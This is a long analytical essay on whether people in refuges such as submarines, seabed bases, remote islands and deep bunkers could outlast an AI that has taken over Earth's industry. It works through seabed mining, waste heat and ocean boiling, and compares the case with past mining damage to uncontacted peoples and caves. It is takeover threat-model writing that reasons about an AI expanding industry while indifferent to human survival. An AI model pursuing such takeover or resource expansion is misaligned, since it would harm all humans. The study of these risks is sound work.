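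For this reason, a plant would do better to leave its collecting material in a natural current than to pump the water. In September 2026, Global Times' *Chinese scientists make key material breakthrough for efficient uranium extraction from seawater* reported on a material that collected 50.4 milligrams of uranium per gram of material in tests on real seawater. Supplying today's reactors would take about 1.3 million tonnes of it, filled once a year. Production is still tiny, and Xinhua describes China's extraction at sea as "kilogram-scale".

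Magnesium is easier to extract from seawater, and an American company produced it that way in Texas for decades until 1998. Lithium producers have little reason to use seawater, because some salt lakes contain thousands of times as much lithium per litre.

### Passing the whole ocean through plants

The ocean holds about 1.34 billion cubic kilometres of water. Passing all of it through plants in ten years would take

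1.34 × 10¹⁸ m³ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁸ s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁹ m³ per second,

or about 4.2 billion cubic metres every second. The table compares this with present flows. The two figures for China come from Xinhua's report, which gives 3.077 million tonnes of desalinated water a day and 193.36 billion tonnes of cooling water a year.

| Flow | Cubic metres per second | Doublings needed to reach 4.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
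| Fresh water from China's desalination plants | 36 | 27 |
| Fresh water from all desalination plants | 1,200 | 22 |
| Seawater that cools Chinese industry | 6,000 | 19 |
| All the world's rivers | 1.2 million | 12 |

China's use of seawater for cooling has grown by 86.4% since 2020, so it doubles every five or six years. At that pace, 19 doublings would take about a century. If world desalination doubled every year, plants would process a volume equal to the whole ocean in about 25 years. Mines growing at the same rate would dig up all of the top kilometre of land slightly sooner.

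Few of the uses in the earlier table could justify so much processing. Fusion plants generating as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight would need the deuterium from only 21,000 cubic metres of seawater a second, and processing the whole ocean at that rate would take two million years. An AI could want more if it sent the deuterium into space, since a tonne would yield about four million times the energy needed to lift it out of Earth's gravity. But tritium is made from lithium, and the sea has over 600 deuterium atoms for each lithium atom, so burning most of the deuterium would require a harder kind of fusion that needs no tritium. Smelting all the sea's magnesium within ten years would use more power than the Earth gets from the Sun.

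Cooling is the most plausible reason for such a flow. A cubic metre of seawater warmed by 10 °C carries away about 41 megajoules of heat. An economy that gave off as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight would need 4.2 billion cubic metres of cooling water a second, enough to use the entire ocean once every ten years. Energy use would reach that level after only about 13 doublings from today's. Each pass would also warm the sea by up to 10 °C, bringing it closer to boiling.

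### Seabed mining and mapping in 2026

An AI may mine metals from the seabed before it extracts those dissolved in the water. The main target is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii where potato-sized lumps called nodules lie on the mud, four to six kilometres down. Nodules contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and about 1% copper, twice the grade of the copper ore mined on land today. The zone's estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules contain enough copper to match about ten years of present output. If output doubled every year, the copper would last three years.

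The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported in October 2026 that nobody had begun commercial-scale seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority, the UN-associated regulator for international waters, delayed its mining rules again in July, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The United States is going ahead without the Authority. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says the company expects a decision by mid-December on its application to mine in international waters.

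In November the US government also held its first sale of seabed mining leases in its own waters, off American Samoa. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, which is $47 per square kilometre. Three days earlier, a federal judge had thrown out the sale's approval under the Endangered Species Act. On November 25 she did the same for a planned sale off the Mariana Islands, according to *Federal judge voids species approval for Marianas deep-sea mining sale* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026). Courts and regulators would not stop an AI that had already taken over, but it would have almost no existing seabed mines to expand.

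It would also lack a good map of the seabed. Seabed 2030 (2026), an international mapping project, announced in April that surveyors had mapped 28.7% of the ocean floor, up from 6% in 2017. Maps that appear to show all of it are mostly rough estimates from satellite measurements of gravity, according to the UN's Ocean Decade programme. Surveyors added about five million square kilometres in the past year. At that rate, mapping the rest would take another 52 years, or about five if the rate doubled every year.

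A refuge might not show up even in the mapped part of the seabed. In water more than three kilometres deep, the project aims for one depth reading every 400 metres, so a refuge the size of an Ohio-class submarine, which is 170 metres long, could lie between readings. Mining companies need much finer surveys to steer their machines.

### Habitats on the seabed

No existing seabed habitat would make a good refuge. The Aquarius laboratory, 19 metres down off Florida, has room for six people and gets its air and power through a surface buoy. Turchin and Green report that the writer David Brin suggested mooring a large underwater base with stores and farms, and using a submarine for its power and transport.

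Such a base would probably be out of reach of nodule miners, because they would work at a depth of four kilometres, where few hulls could withstand the pressure. A single nodule operation might strip 200 square kilometres a year. If the number of operations doubled every year, starting from one, they would cover the whole Clarion-Clipperton Zone in about 14 years without touching anything in shallow water. But an AI would put its cooling intakes, cables, harbours and dredgers in shallow water near land.

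A seabed base has no rock to hide it. On a flat, muddy bottom, a steel structure shows up clearly on the high-resolution sonar that builders use before laying a pipe. The machines might go around the base to avoid clearing away thousands of tonnes of steel, but if they didn't, the base couldn't move out of their way.

### Submarines among the machines

Most of the instruments that could reveal a bunker work badly on a submarine. A submarine holding its depth weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it has almost no effect on gravity at a distance. Seawater also conducts electricity so well that the field from a 100 Hz electromagnetic survey loses about two-thirds of its strength in 25 metres, compared with 1,600 metres in dry granite. Magnetometers work better, but only at close range. Ten thousand tonnes of steel would change the Earth's magnetic field by about 2 nanotesla at 500 metres,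 and navies demagnetise their submarines to reduce this effect.

Sound is the main way to find a hidden submarine, because low-frequency sound can cross an entire ocean. When the Argentine submarine *San Juan* sank in 2017, stations of the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network about 6,000 and 8,000 kilometres away recorded the sound. Searchers still took a year to find the wreck, 900 metres down. A quiet submarine makes far less noise than a collapsing hull, and the noise of pumps and mining machines would help mask it. But underwater vehicles would need sonar to avoid hitting each other, and that sonar would detect any unknown hull nearby.

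Intakes pose less danger than their size suggests. For an intake on the seabed that draws Q cubic metres a second evenly from all directions, the water r metres away moves towards it at

Q ÷ (2π × r²) metres per second.

If a million intakes drew in the whole ocean over ten years, each would take in 4,200 cubic metres of water a second, and they would be about 19 kilometres apart. A submarine moving quietly at five knots could escape from any point more than 16 metres from an intake. A kilometre away, water would move towards the intake at less than a millimetre a second, slower than most ocean currents.

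Pipes and cables hanging in the water are a bigger hazard. At five knots, a submarine covers about 81,000 kilometres a year. If each of those million plants had one pipe reaching the surface, a crew sailing without sonar would hit one about three times a year. Sonar would help them avoid pumps and thick pipes, though perhaps not a thin, silent cable. They would be safer staying in one place until machines approached. Turchin and Green also recommend staying in one place, because it reduces engine wear.

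### Islands

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green make the same point as the tournament's forecasters, that a hostile AI might not bother to hunt small remote groups, but add that it could change its view of the risk they pose. Distance also gives some protection from an indifferent AI, which would build first where roads, ports and power already existed. One of their preferred refuges is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has about 45 residents and 3,000 sheep but no airport, and the round trip from Réunion by ship takes 28 days.

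Many of the features that Turchin and Green look for in a refuge would also suit a factory, such as a sheltered harbour, fresh water, firm ground well above the waves, and plenty of energy from wind or volcanic heat. Kerguelen has these, as well as a cold sea for cooling. Its rock is mostly ordinary basalt, so it would attract few miners while there was ore elsewhere. But the top ten metres of its 7,000 square kilometres contain only about 190 billion tonnes of rock, or two years of present human extraction, which an economy 32 times the size of today's could quarry in three weeks.

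An AI could also make an island uninhabitable without landing on it. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who probably number fewer than 100 and attack anyone who approaches, get much of their food from the shallow water around their reefs. Plants that draw in seawater for cooling kill the fish eggs and larvae that pass through them, and dredging buries reefs in silt. If the fishery failed, the islanders would have only their forest to live on and no ships to leave on.

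### Food, spare parts and a changing sea

A submarine can leave a spoiled bay or a mined stretch of seabed within hours, but moving doesn't help if the whole ocean changes. If the sea lost its oxygen, the crew could still breathe, since they make their own by splitting water, but the fish would die. Warming would be worse. Turchin and Green expect a submarine to survive a hot spell by going deep, which might be the only place with water cold enough to keep its reactor safe. That water would also be useful for cooling power plants, and if they pumped it up and returned it warm, the depths would heat up much faster than from sunlight alone.

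After a few years, the crew would depend on the sea for food. Turchin and Green propose fishing, growing seaweed on board, or filtering plankton. Filtering would be very hard in the open ocean, where a cubic metre near the surface holds perhaps 10 milligrams of animal plankton by dry weight. Feeding 155 people 600 grams a day each would mean filtering about 108 cubic metres of water a second, three times the output of all China's desalination plants. Fishing takes less effort because the fish have already gathered the plankton, but it works only as long as there are fish to catch.

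Spare parts are harder to replace than food. The crew could carry metal 3D printers for small repairs, but couldn't print a new propeller shaft or scrape a hull clean at sea. Most submarines also remove carbon dioxide from their air with chemicals that eventually run out. After about five years the vessel would need a dock. Existing naval docks are in large ports, where an AI's ships and coastal plants would be most concentrated.

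Turchin and Green propose giving each submarine its own uninhabited "port island", with docks, stores and fertile ground. They suggest Kerguelen as one possible site and estimate that a fleet of ten submarines with such islands could last 50 years. That would work only if the AI left the islands alone for the same 50 years.

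## What human mining has done to hidden people, species and caves

Miners, loggers and quarry workers have often come upon hidden people, caves and animals while looking for something else. Some changed their plans as a result, but others carried on.

### Peoples who avoid contact

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. UN News (2024) gives a total of about 200, but includes groups in the early stages of contact. These people know that outsiders exist and avoid them, often because earlier meetings ended in killings or epidemics.

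Outsiders have better evidence of these groups than they had 25 years ago. Survival International attributes this to easier communications and more monitoring, but also to growing pressure on the forests, which has forced some groups into view.

Survival International estimates that extractive industries threaten more than 90% of the groups. Logging threatens nearly 65% and mining more than 40%, with many groups facing both. It also judges that more than 90 groups could disappear within ten years. Survival International campaigns against these industries, and it made its own assessment of which groups are threatened. The UN's total supports its count of groups but not its percentages, and the forecast is hard to check because outsiders are supposed to leave these people alone.

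In most recorded contacts, disease has killed far more of these people than violence has. In the Brazilian Amazon, three-quarters of the peoples who survived contact lost more than 80% of their population. Prospecting alone can start an epidemic. More than half of Peru's Nahua died after oil exploration opened up their land. In 1981 the Brazilian official Sydney Possuelo took doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter on an expedition to the Arara people, but the Arara still fell ill and died. Brazil then adopted a policy of avoiding contact.

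Violence continues on a smaller scale than in the 1960s. Karapiru, an Awá man from Brazil, saw attackers massacre his family. He then hid in the forest for about ten years, walking more than 400 miles.

Loss of land kills more slowly, and its victims are harder to count. Loggers and miners drive away game and poison rivers, so people go hungry or move. Two Awá sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, avoided outsiders for years until loggers surrounded them in 2014. They took shelter in a settled Awá village, where both caught severe flu and tuberculosis. They later returned to the forest, where Jakarewyj died. A doctor would attribute her death to disease, though she fell ill because she had lost her hiding place.

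Nobody has a worldwide breakdown of these deaths by cause. Survival International thinks mass deaths go underreported, and that mining and ranching are at least as likely to cause them as guns.

### Nickel on Halmahera

About 500 of the roughly 3,500 Hongana Manyawa, a hunter-gatherer people on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, live without contact with outsiders. The world's largest nickel mine is on the same island. Weda Bay Nickel, a joint venture part-owned by the French company Eramet, runs the mine and holds a concession of 450 square kilometres, according to The Japan Times (2025). According to Survival International's mapping, 85% of that concession, or about 380 square kilometres, is on the uncontacted group's land.

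Survival International's 2024 report on the island, *Ausgebremst*, found that at least 19 mining companies held concessions there, which together covered about 40% of the group's territory. If that is correct, the territory is at least 950 square kilometres, or nearly two for each uncontacted person. *Uncontacted Indigenous group under threat from nickel mining* (Heath, 2026) reports that the government had allotted more than half of the territory to mining and logging by June 2026.

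Survival International says that Eramet had known about these people since at least 2013, six years before mining began, and had publicly denied that they existed. It also cites leaked reports in which researchers working for the company planned to contact and settle the group, partly to obtain its consent to the mine, which international law requires. The United Nations holds that uncontacted peoples can't give such consent, because asking them would endanger them, and that their avoidance of outsiders counts as a refusal.

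Eramet has since said that it is aware of the Hongana Manyawa and recognises the "critical importance" of responsible mining, according to Facts and Details' *Weda Bay*. The company also points to 14,000 direct jobs.

Ngigoro, who was born uncontacted on Halmahera and left the forest at 12, saw two excavators there during a protest in 2018. When he returned in 2020, there were many more. Two campaign groups told Anya and Gorbiano (2024) that the mining was stripping the forest and polluting the surrounding water. A widely shared video showed emaciated people coming out of the trees to beg for food. Eyewitnesses reported that police guarding a logging company shot and killed an uncontacted man in 2023, and outsiders don't know how many others have died.

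Public pressure has had some effect on the companies that would use the nickel. In 2024 the German chemical company BASF and Eramet cancelled a $2.6 billion refinery. Survival International credits its own lobbying, while both companies cited market conditions. The cancellation did not affect the existing mine. Tesla has considered supporting a no-go zone.

### Juukan Gorge

Rio Tinto knew even more about what it would destroy at Juukan Gorge, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. On 24 May 2020 the company blasted two rock shelters there to extend an iron ore mine. One contained evidence that people had used it over a period of 46,000 years.

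*Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, shows that Rio Tinto had learned of the shelter's importance from research it funded. Studies uncovered about 7,000 artefacts, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair that linked the site genetically to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura peoples. An archaeological report ranked the shelter as having "the highest archaeological significance in Australia".

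Rio Tinto had four options for expanding the mine, and three would have spared the shelters. It chose the fourth because that gave it the most ore. The committee found no evidence that the company ever told the traditional owners about the other three.

JURIST (2020) values the extra ore at $134 million, Scoop's *Irresponsible Happenings* at AU$135 million, and the Indigenous broadcaster NIRS at $188 million. Rio Tinto's underlying earnings for 2020 were US$12.4 billion, so even the highest estimate, if it is in Australian dollars, equals about four days of earnings.

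The blast was legal because a state minister had consented to it in 2013 under the Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972. The Act provided no way to reconsider that consent when later evidence showed how important the site was. The traditional owners' agreement with Rio Tinto barred them from criticising its operations, and from seeking legal protection for the site without its permission. The committee called Rio Tinto's role "inexcusable", and also found that each side was largely unaware of the other's plans and concerns until it was too late.

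Reuters reported that the company's chief executive and two other senior leaders lost their jobs. The inquiry's final report, *A Way Forward* (Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, 2021), treated the case as part of a pattern of legal destruction. It called for a new national legal framework and recommended that traditional owners have a right to withhold consent.

Western Australia replaced the 1972 Act on 1 July 2023 but repealed the new Act on 15 November, according to the law firm Moray & Agnew. The state then brought back the 1972 Act with amendments. The Western Australian Government's *Aboriginal cultural heritage legislation amended* says that the amended Act prohibits gag clauses and gives native title groups equal rights to have a minister's decision reviewed. A landowner who already has consent to damage a site must also report relevant new information within 21 days,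 according to Granich Partners' *Same but different* (2024). That duty covers cases like Juukan Gorge, where the best evidence arrived after the consent.

### Caves and the animals in them

In 2000, miners driving a tunnel at Naica, a lead, zinc and silver mine in northern Mexico, broke into a cave about 290 metres underground. It held gypsum crystals up to 11 metres long, among the largest natural crystals ever found. The cave has a volume of 5,000 to 6,000 cubic metres, slightly more than a sphere with a radius of 10 metres. Companies had mined the mountain for about a century without finding the cave.

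Hot water filled the cave until the mine's pumps lowered the water table. Even then, the air was nearly saturated and reached 58 °C, so visitors without cooling suits could stay only about ten minutes. The company fitted a door and let scientists in. The crystals were gypsum, which was worth little to a company mining lead and silver, so sparing them cost it almost nothing. Flooding halted mining in 2015, the pumping stopped, and water filled the cave again.

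Prospectors also find animals. In 2020, biologists checking mineral exploration holes in Western Australia's goldfields caught a blind millipede 60 metres down. It had 1,306 legs, more than any other known animal. Biologists have estimated that some 4,000 species live underground in the western half of Australia, most of them still unnamed. Many live only in a single hill or patch of groundwater, so one pit can destroy a species' entire habitat.

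Western Australia therefore expects mining companies to look for underground animals before digging in likely habitat. In 2007 the state's environmental regulator advised against an iron ore mine at Mesa A, a flat-topped hill in the Pilbara. The rock that Rio Tinto's joint venture wanted to mine was home to schizomids, which are blind, a few millimetres long and related to spiders. The government eventually allowed the mine on condition that the company leave part of the hill unmined.

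In 2016 the regulator recommended rejecting Yeelirrie, a proposed uranium mine in the same state, because several groundwater species might go extinct. The minister approved the mine anyway in 2017, and the courts upheld the decision. Uranium prices were low, the company never built the mine, and its state approval lapsed in 2022.

The Malaysian snail *Plectostoma sciaphilum* lived on one limestone hill, Bukit Panching. Zoologists described it in 1952. Quarrying later removed the whole hill, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature now lists the snail as extinct.

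A species can also disappear before anyone finds it. In 2006, workers at a limestone quarry near Ramla in Israel exposed a cave with no natural entrance. Biologists found eight species there that were new to science. They found only dead remains of one, a blind scorpion. They suspected that pumping groundwater from the region had shrunk the cave's underground lake and the scorpion's food supply before anyone knew the cave existed.

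### What decided the outcomes

The table compares six of these cases.

| Case | Did anyone know before the damage? | Who could have stopped the work | Cost of a detour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halmahera | Yes | Government and mining company | Much of a large nickel concession | Mining continues |
| Juukan Gorge | Yes | Rio Tinto, and the minister in 2013 | About AU$135–188 million | Blast destroyed the most important shelter |
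| Bukit Panching snail | Yes | Quarry owner and authorities | Limestone from one hill | Extinct |
| Israeli cave scorpion | No | Nobody, without knowing | Unknown | Probably extinct |
| Naica crystals | No | Mining company | Almost nothing | Company preserved them |
| Mesa A schizomids | Yes | State government | Part of the ore | Company left some habitat |

Finding a site early did not always protect it. At Mesa A, early discovery gave the government time to change the mine, but at Juukan Gorge it mainly gave archaeologists time to remove artefacts. Late discovery did little harm at Naica, because a tunnel had opened only one side of the cave and the company had no use for the rest.

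The people and animals with the most to lose had little or no power to object. The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura had signed away their right to protest. The uncontacted Hongana Manyawa cannot go to court, so they depend on outsiders, who can face danger themselves. The UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders has raised allegations that Dewi Anakoda, a Tobelo woman who has guided Survival International's researchers on Halmahera, was physically attacked and intimidated.

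Legal protection also depends on where officials draw the boundaries. Brazil was among the first countries to create reserves closed to extractive industries. But when officials marked out the Kinja people's territory, they left out the area of the Pitinga tin mine so that mining could go ahead. Survival International reports that four uncontacted groups may live in that area. It also says that illegal miners have invaded the lands of at least 50 uncontacted groups in the Brazilian Amazon.

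Rio Tinto could easily have afforded to spare the Juukan shelters, but destroying them looked cheaper once it had legal consent and the other party to its agreement was silent. The resignations and public anger came too late to save the shelters, though they may have made companies more careful elsewhere.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI that had taken over would not face the kind of pressure that changed the Mesa A mine and may have helped stop the refinery on Halmahera. Its mining would also have fewer witnesses. Loggers and mineworkers filmed some of the encounters that brought the Hongana Manyawa to public attention, and Survival International consulted whistleblowers who knew the mine. Robots would have no reason to leak videos, and no human who received one would have the power to intervene.

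The Naica case would change least if an AI were doing the mining, because the company could preserve the crystals without giving up any ore. An AI might likewise leave a refuge alone if it had no use for the rock around it. It might have no reason to give up something useful, though, and Juukan Gorge shows that even people with some concern for a site may refuse to mine around it when doing so would be fairly cheap.

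Machines would be less dangerous than miners in one important respect, because they don't carry measles or flu. An economy run entirely by robots would avoid the main cause of death in past contacts, provided it didn't drive infected survivors from elsewhere into the same forest. Its roads wouldn't bring in settlers, ranchers or missionaries either. Death tolls from past contacts are therefore a poor guide to the harm robots would do, and the slower effects of lost land are a better one.

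Violence is harder to predict. In Paraguay, a group of Ayoreo who had never had contact with outsiders saw a bulldozer heading for their house and tried to kill it with spears. The spears hit its metal sides, and the people ran. A robot bulldozer might not respond to such an attack, but it would still flatten the house.

An AI might also survey far more carefully than miners do. It could find a cave like the one in Israel before its pumps drained the water, and avoid breaking into a void like Naica's by accident. But a careful survey would protect a refuge only where avoiding it suited the AI anyway. In the worst human cases, the companies already knew enough to avoid the damage they caused.

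The much larger scale of AI mining would also matter. Satellite mapping published in 2022 found about 100,000 square kilometres of mines worldwide, or 0.07% of all land, in patches averaging about 1.5 kilometres across. The table uses the formula for randomly placed pits to show how differently the scale of mining affects a bunker and a hunting territory. The territory is a square 31 kilometres wide, close to the minimum area implied by the Halmahera figures.

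| Share of land mined | Chance that a mine touches a 100-metre bunker site | Chance that a mine touches a 31-kilometre territory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07%, as today | 0.08% | 27% |
| 0.7% | 0.8% | 96% |

Real mines are clustered and often shallow, so these figures are only a rough comparison. People can also remain in a territory after mining reaches it. The Hongana Manyawa have stayed on Halmahera through several years of mining by moving deeper into the forest, which they can do only while enough forest remains.

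The survival of uncontacted peoples until now gives limited reassurance. Most of the groups that once lived on accessible land with valuable timber, rubber or ore have already had contact or died out. The remaining groups mostly live on land that was too remote or unprofitable for earlier industries. Their survival shows how well people can hide on land that industry does not want, and rising demand for nickel has already ended that protection for one group.

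## Whether heat, empty stores or excavation would end a refuge first

How soon an AI would dig up a refuge matters only if the people inside are still alive by then. Land that nobody wants to mine can still become too hot to live on, and a bunker can run out of food decades before any machine digs near it.

### Stores that run out

Waiting doesn't help against industrial expansion, and no publicly documented stockpile would supply a full refuge for more than about five years.

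Larger stockpiles are possible. If each person eats 600 grams of dry food a day, 100 people need about 22 tonnes a year. Twenty years of food would weigh 440 tonnes and fill only about 3% of a spherical hall with a radius of 20 metres. Well-sealed grain and beans keep for 25 to 30 years, so shelf life would limit how long an even larger stockpile could last.

To last indefinitely, a refuge has to make or recycle everything its occupants use up, including oxygen, medicines and spare parts. It also needs enough people to raise and train the next generation. Growing food takes most of the power. A person eats about 120 watts' worth of food, but growing crops under lamps turns only one or two per cent of the electricity into food, so feeding each person takes about 8 kilowatts. Growing hydrogen-fed bacteria as food might take a tenth as much.

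Machinery also breaks down. If a refuge has a 5% chance each year of a failure that its occupants can't repair, it has an even chance of lasting 13 or 14 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. The yearly risk would have to be about 0.15% for the refuge to have an even chance of lasting 450 years. An uncontacted people has no such machinery, but it depends entirely on the climate outside.

### Why industry heats the planet

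Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, ask how long a planet could stay habitable if its energy use kept growing. They start from the second law of thermodynamics. A power station that converts energy into useful work with efficiency η releases the remaining share, 1 − η, as heat immediately. The useful work becomes heat a little later. A motor's work turns into heat through friction, and a computer chip turns practically all of its electricity into heat.

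Most of the energy used by an economy on the ground would warm the ground, air or sea, with a few exceptions. A tonne of aluminium holds about 8.6 megawatt-hours of chemical energy, which is released as heat only if the metal burns or corrodes. Energy that carries a rocket out of Earth's gravity leaves with the rocket.

The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. It absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount, which corresponds to a temperature of 255 kelvin (−18 °C). The surface averages 288 kelvin (15 °C) because greenhouse gases trap some of the outgoing heat. World energy use of about 20 terawatts adds only 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

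The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds Q watts per square metre and nothing else changes, the surface therefore warms by

288 × ((1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1) kelvin.

Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,000 times present energy use, so energy use would match it after about 13 doublings. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat, which would raise its radiating temperature by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, from 255 to 303 kelvin. The average surface temperature would rise by the same factor, to about 69 °C.

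### How much warming people could survive

People would die well before that. The table applies the formula to several thresholds. Balbi and Lingam take the 6, 12 and 42 °C thresholds from earlier research on ecosystems, heat stress and the loss of oceans.

| Surface warming | Expected effect | Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of ecosystems worldwide | 520 | 9.0 |
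| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | Planet starts losing its water to space | 4,400 | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | Average surface reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 13.4 |

Warming of 12 °C would still leave some cold places habitable. Kerguelen, which averages about 5 °C now, might become as mild as southern Italy, and people might be able to live there if its sheep still had grass. Warming of 42 °C would raise the planet's average to 57 °C, which nobody could survive outdoors for long. A refuge somewhere cold would therefore last about two economic doublings longer, which is 60 years at the recent human growth rate but only two years if the economy doubles yearly.

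Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the Earth would reach 100 °C in 333 years at 3% growth and in 67 years at 15%. Electricity use has recently grown by about 3% a year, and data centres' use by 15%.

The 67-year figure comes from applying the data centres' growth rate to all the world's energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and growth from that base would take about 40 years longer to reach the same limit. Their calculation also appears to start from the radiating temperature of 255 kelvin. If it started from the actual surface temperature, the limit would be reached about five years sooner at 15% growth. Neither correction matters much for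 an AI economy that doubles every year.

The simple formula omits two opposing effects. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and the extra vapour would more than double the eventual warming. The ocean delays the warming because it heats slowly. If the economy doubled every year and the heat mixed through the top 100 metres of the sea, the two effects together would delay the thresholds by about a year. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against a climate simulation for regions releasing 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

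Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from sunlight the Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and efficient panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. At a more realistic efficiency of 25%, they would add about 1.2 units, compared with about three from a nuclear plant.

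There is also a limit to how much solar power can warm the planet. If black panels covered all of it, the surface would warm by about 27 °C. To get more energy, an AI would have to use nuclear power or bring in sunlight from space. This limit wouldn't protect uncontacted peoples, who would lose their forests to the panels.

An indifferent AI would have little reason to stop at temperatures that kill people. Heat engines become less efficient as their surroundings warm, but the loss is probably too small to halt an economy that was still doubling. With steam at 600 kelvin, the best possible efficiency falls from 50% to 43% as the surroundings warm from 300 to 343 kelvin. Many ordinary chips also keep working at 85 °C or more.

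### Boiling the oceans

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence whose industry heats the planet until the seas boil. A review in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, describes this as an AI that "boils the oceans dry by using them for coolant". *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, stresses that the book's extinction story isn't a prediction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also mentions boiling oceans as one way industrial expansion could kill people by default, but adds that an AI might keep some people alive in a shelter while doing this.

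The ocean has a mass of about 1.37 × 10²¹ kilograms and an average temperature of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of it to 100 °C takes about 0.38 megajoules, and turning it to steam takes another 2.26. Boiling it all away would therefore take

1.37 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 MJ/kg ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

This figure is rough because the weight of the steam would raise the boiling point as the sea shrank. It equals 5.7 million years of energy use at the present rate. An economy that released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would need about 940 years to supply it, even if none of that heat escaped to space. There would be enough fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater could release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules, enough to boil the ocean more than 4,000 times.

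If energy use doubled every year and the planet kept all the heat, the ocean would be gone in about 22 years. By then industry would be releasing about 650 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Machines on the surface probably could not work in those conditions, so growth would almost certainly slow before then.

Heat would endanger people in refuges before the ocean dried up. On the same schedule, warming would reach 12 °C after ten years, with nearly all the water still in the sea. If a bunker somehow lasted until the ocean was dry, steam would press on its doors at about 260 atmospheres, the same pressure as under a kilometre of rock.

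### Darkness and cold

Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could also freeze the living world by enclosing the Sun in solar collectors. Christiano replied that the by-products of rapid industry on Earth were a much more important and plausible danger. The order of construction supports Christiano's view, because the first mines and power stations would be on Earth, and a swarm of collectors large enough to darken the Sun would come later.

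By the same fourth-power rule, even a partial swarm that blocked a tenth of the sunlight would cool the surface by about 7 °C, enough to ruin many harvests. An AI might block sunlight deliberately to offset more waste heat. With no sunlight at all, industry could release 121,000 terawatts and leave the average temperature where it is now. People in the forests and on the islands would not freeze, but they would starve without sunlight to grow food. A bunker that grew food under its own lamps would be unaffected.

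### Heat trapped inside a refuge

Surface heat would take about three centuries to pass through 100 metres of rock, moving in as slowly as a refuge's own heat moves out. The time grows with the square of the depth, so surface heat would reach a basement four metres down in about six months. A command bunker under hundreds of metres of granite would stay near its present temperature for centuries if its occupants didn't heat it themselves.

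They would, though, because the same rock keeps heat in. A sphere of radius r metres whose walls are ΔT degrees warmer than the distant rock eventually loses

4π × k × r × ΔT watts,

where k is how well the rock conducts heat, about 3 watts per metre per degree for granite. With a radius of 20 metres and walls 15 degrees warmer than the rock, the sphere loses about 11 kilowatts. That is the body heat of 100 people sitting still, with nothing left over for lamps, fans or cooking. Fresh rock absorbs more at the beginning, about three times as much after a year and 1.6 times as much after ten, so a refuge can seem well cooled for years and then slowly become too hot.

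Losing heat to the rock is harder at depth because the rock is warmer. At 500 metres it is at about 24 °C, so walls 15 degrees warmer would be at 39 °C, which would kill people in damp air. If the occupants kept the walls at 30 °C, the sphere would lose only 4.5 kilowatts, which is the body heat of about 40 people.

Growing food under lamps would add far more heat. At 8 kilowatts per person, lamps for 100 people would release 800 kilowatts, about 70 times what the sphere can lose. A sphere would need a radius of 1.4 kilometres to lose that much. Long tunnels lose more heat for their volume because they have more wall. After 50 years, each metre of a tunnel six metres wide would still lose about 95 watts, so 8.4 kilometres of tunnel would be enough if the branches were too far apart to warm one another. But drills would be much more likely to hit a refuge that large.

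Any smaller refuge that grows its own food under lamps therefore needs an outlet for its heat. Removing 800 kilowatts takes 44 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C, or 19 litres of groundwater a second if the water warms by 10 °C. A thermal camera would easily detect a shaft blowing out that much warm air on a cold night. Groundwater hides the heat better, but the refuge would then depend on an aquifer that a nearby mine might drain.

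The outlet also exposes the refuge to the climate outside, and ventilation brings heat in once the surface is hotter than the rooms. A heat pump can still move heat out, as a refrigerator does in a warm kitchen. With the rooms at 25 °C and the surface at 69 °C, a perfect heat pump would need power equal to about 15% of the heat it moved, and a real one might need a third. The occupants could keep this up as long as neither the power supply nor the pumps failed for long.

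### Air and water

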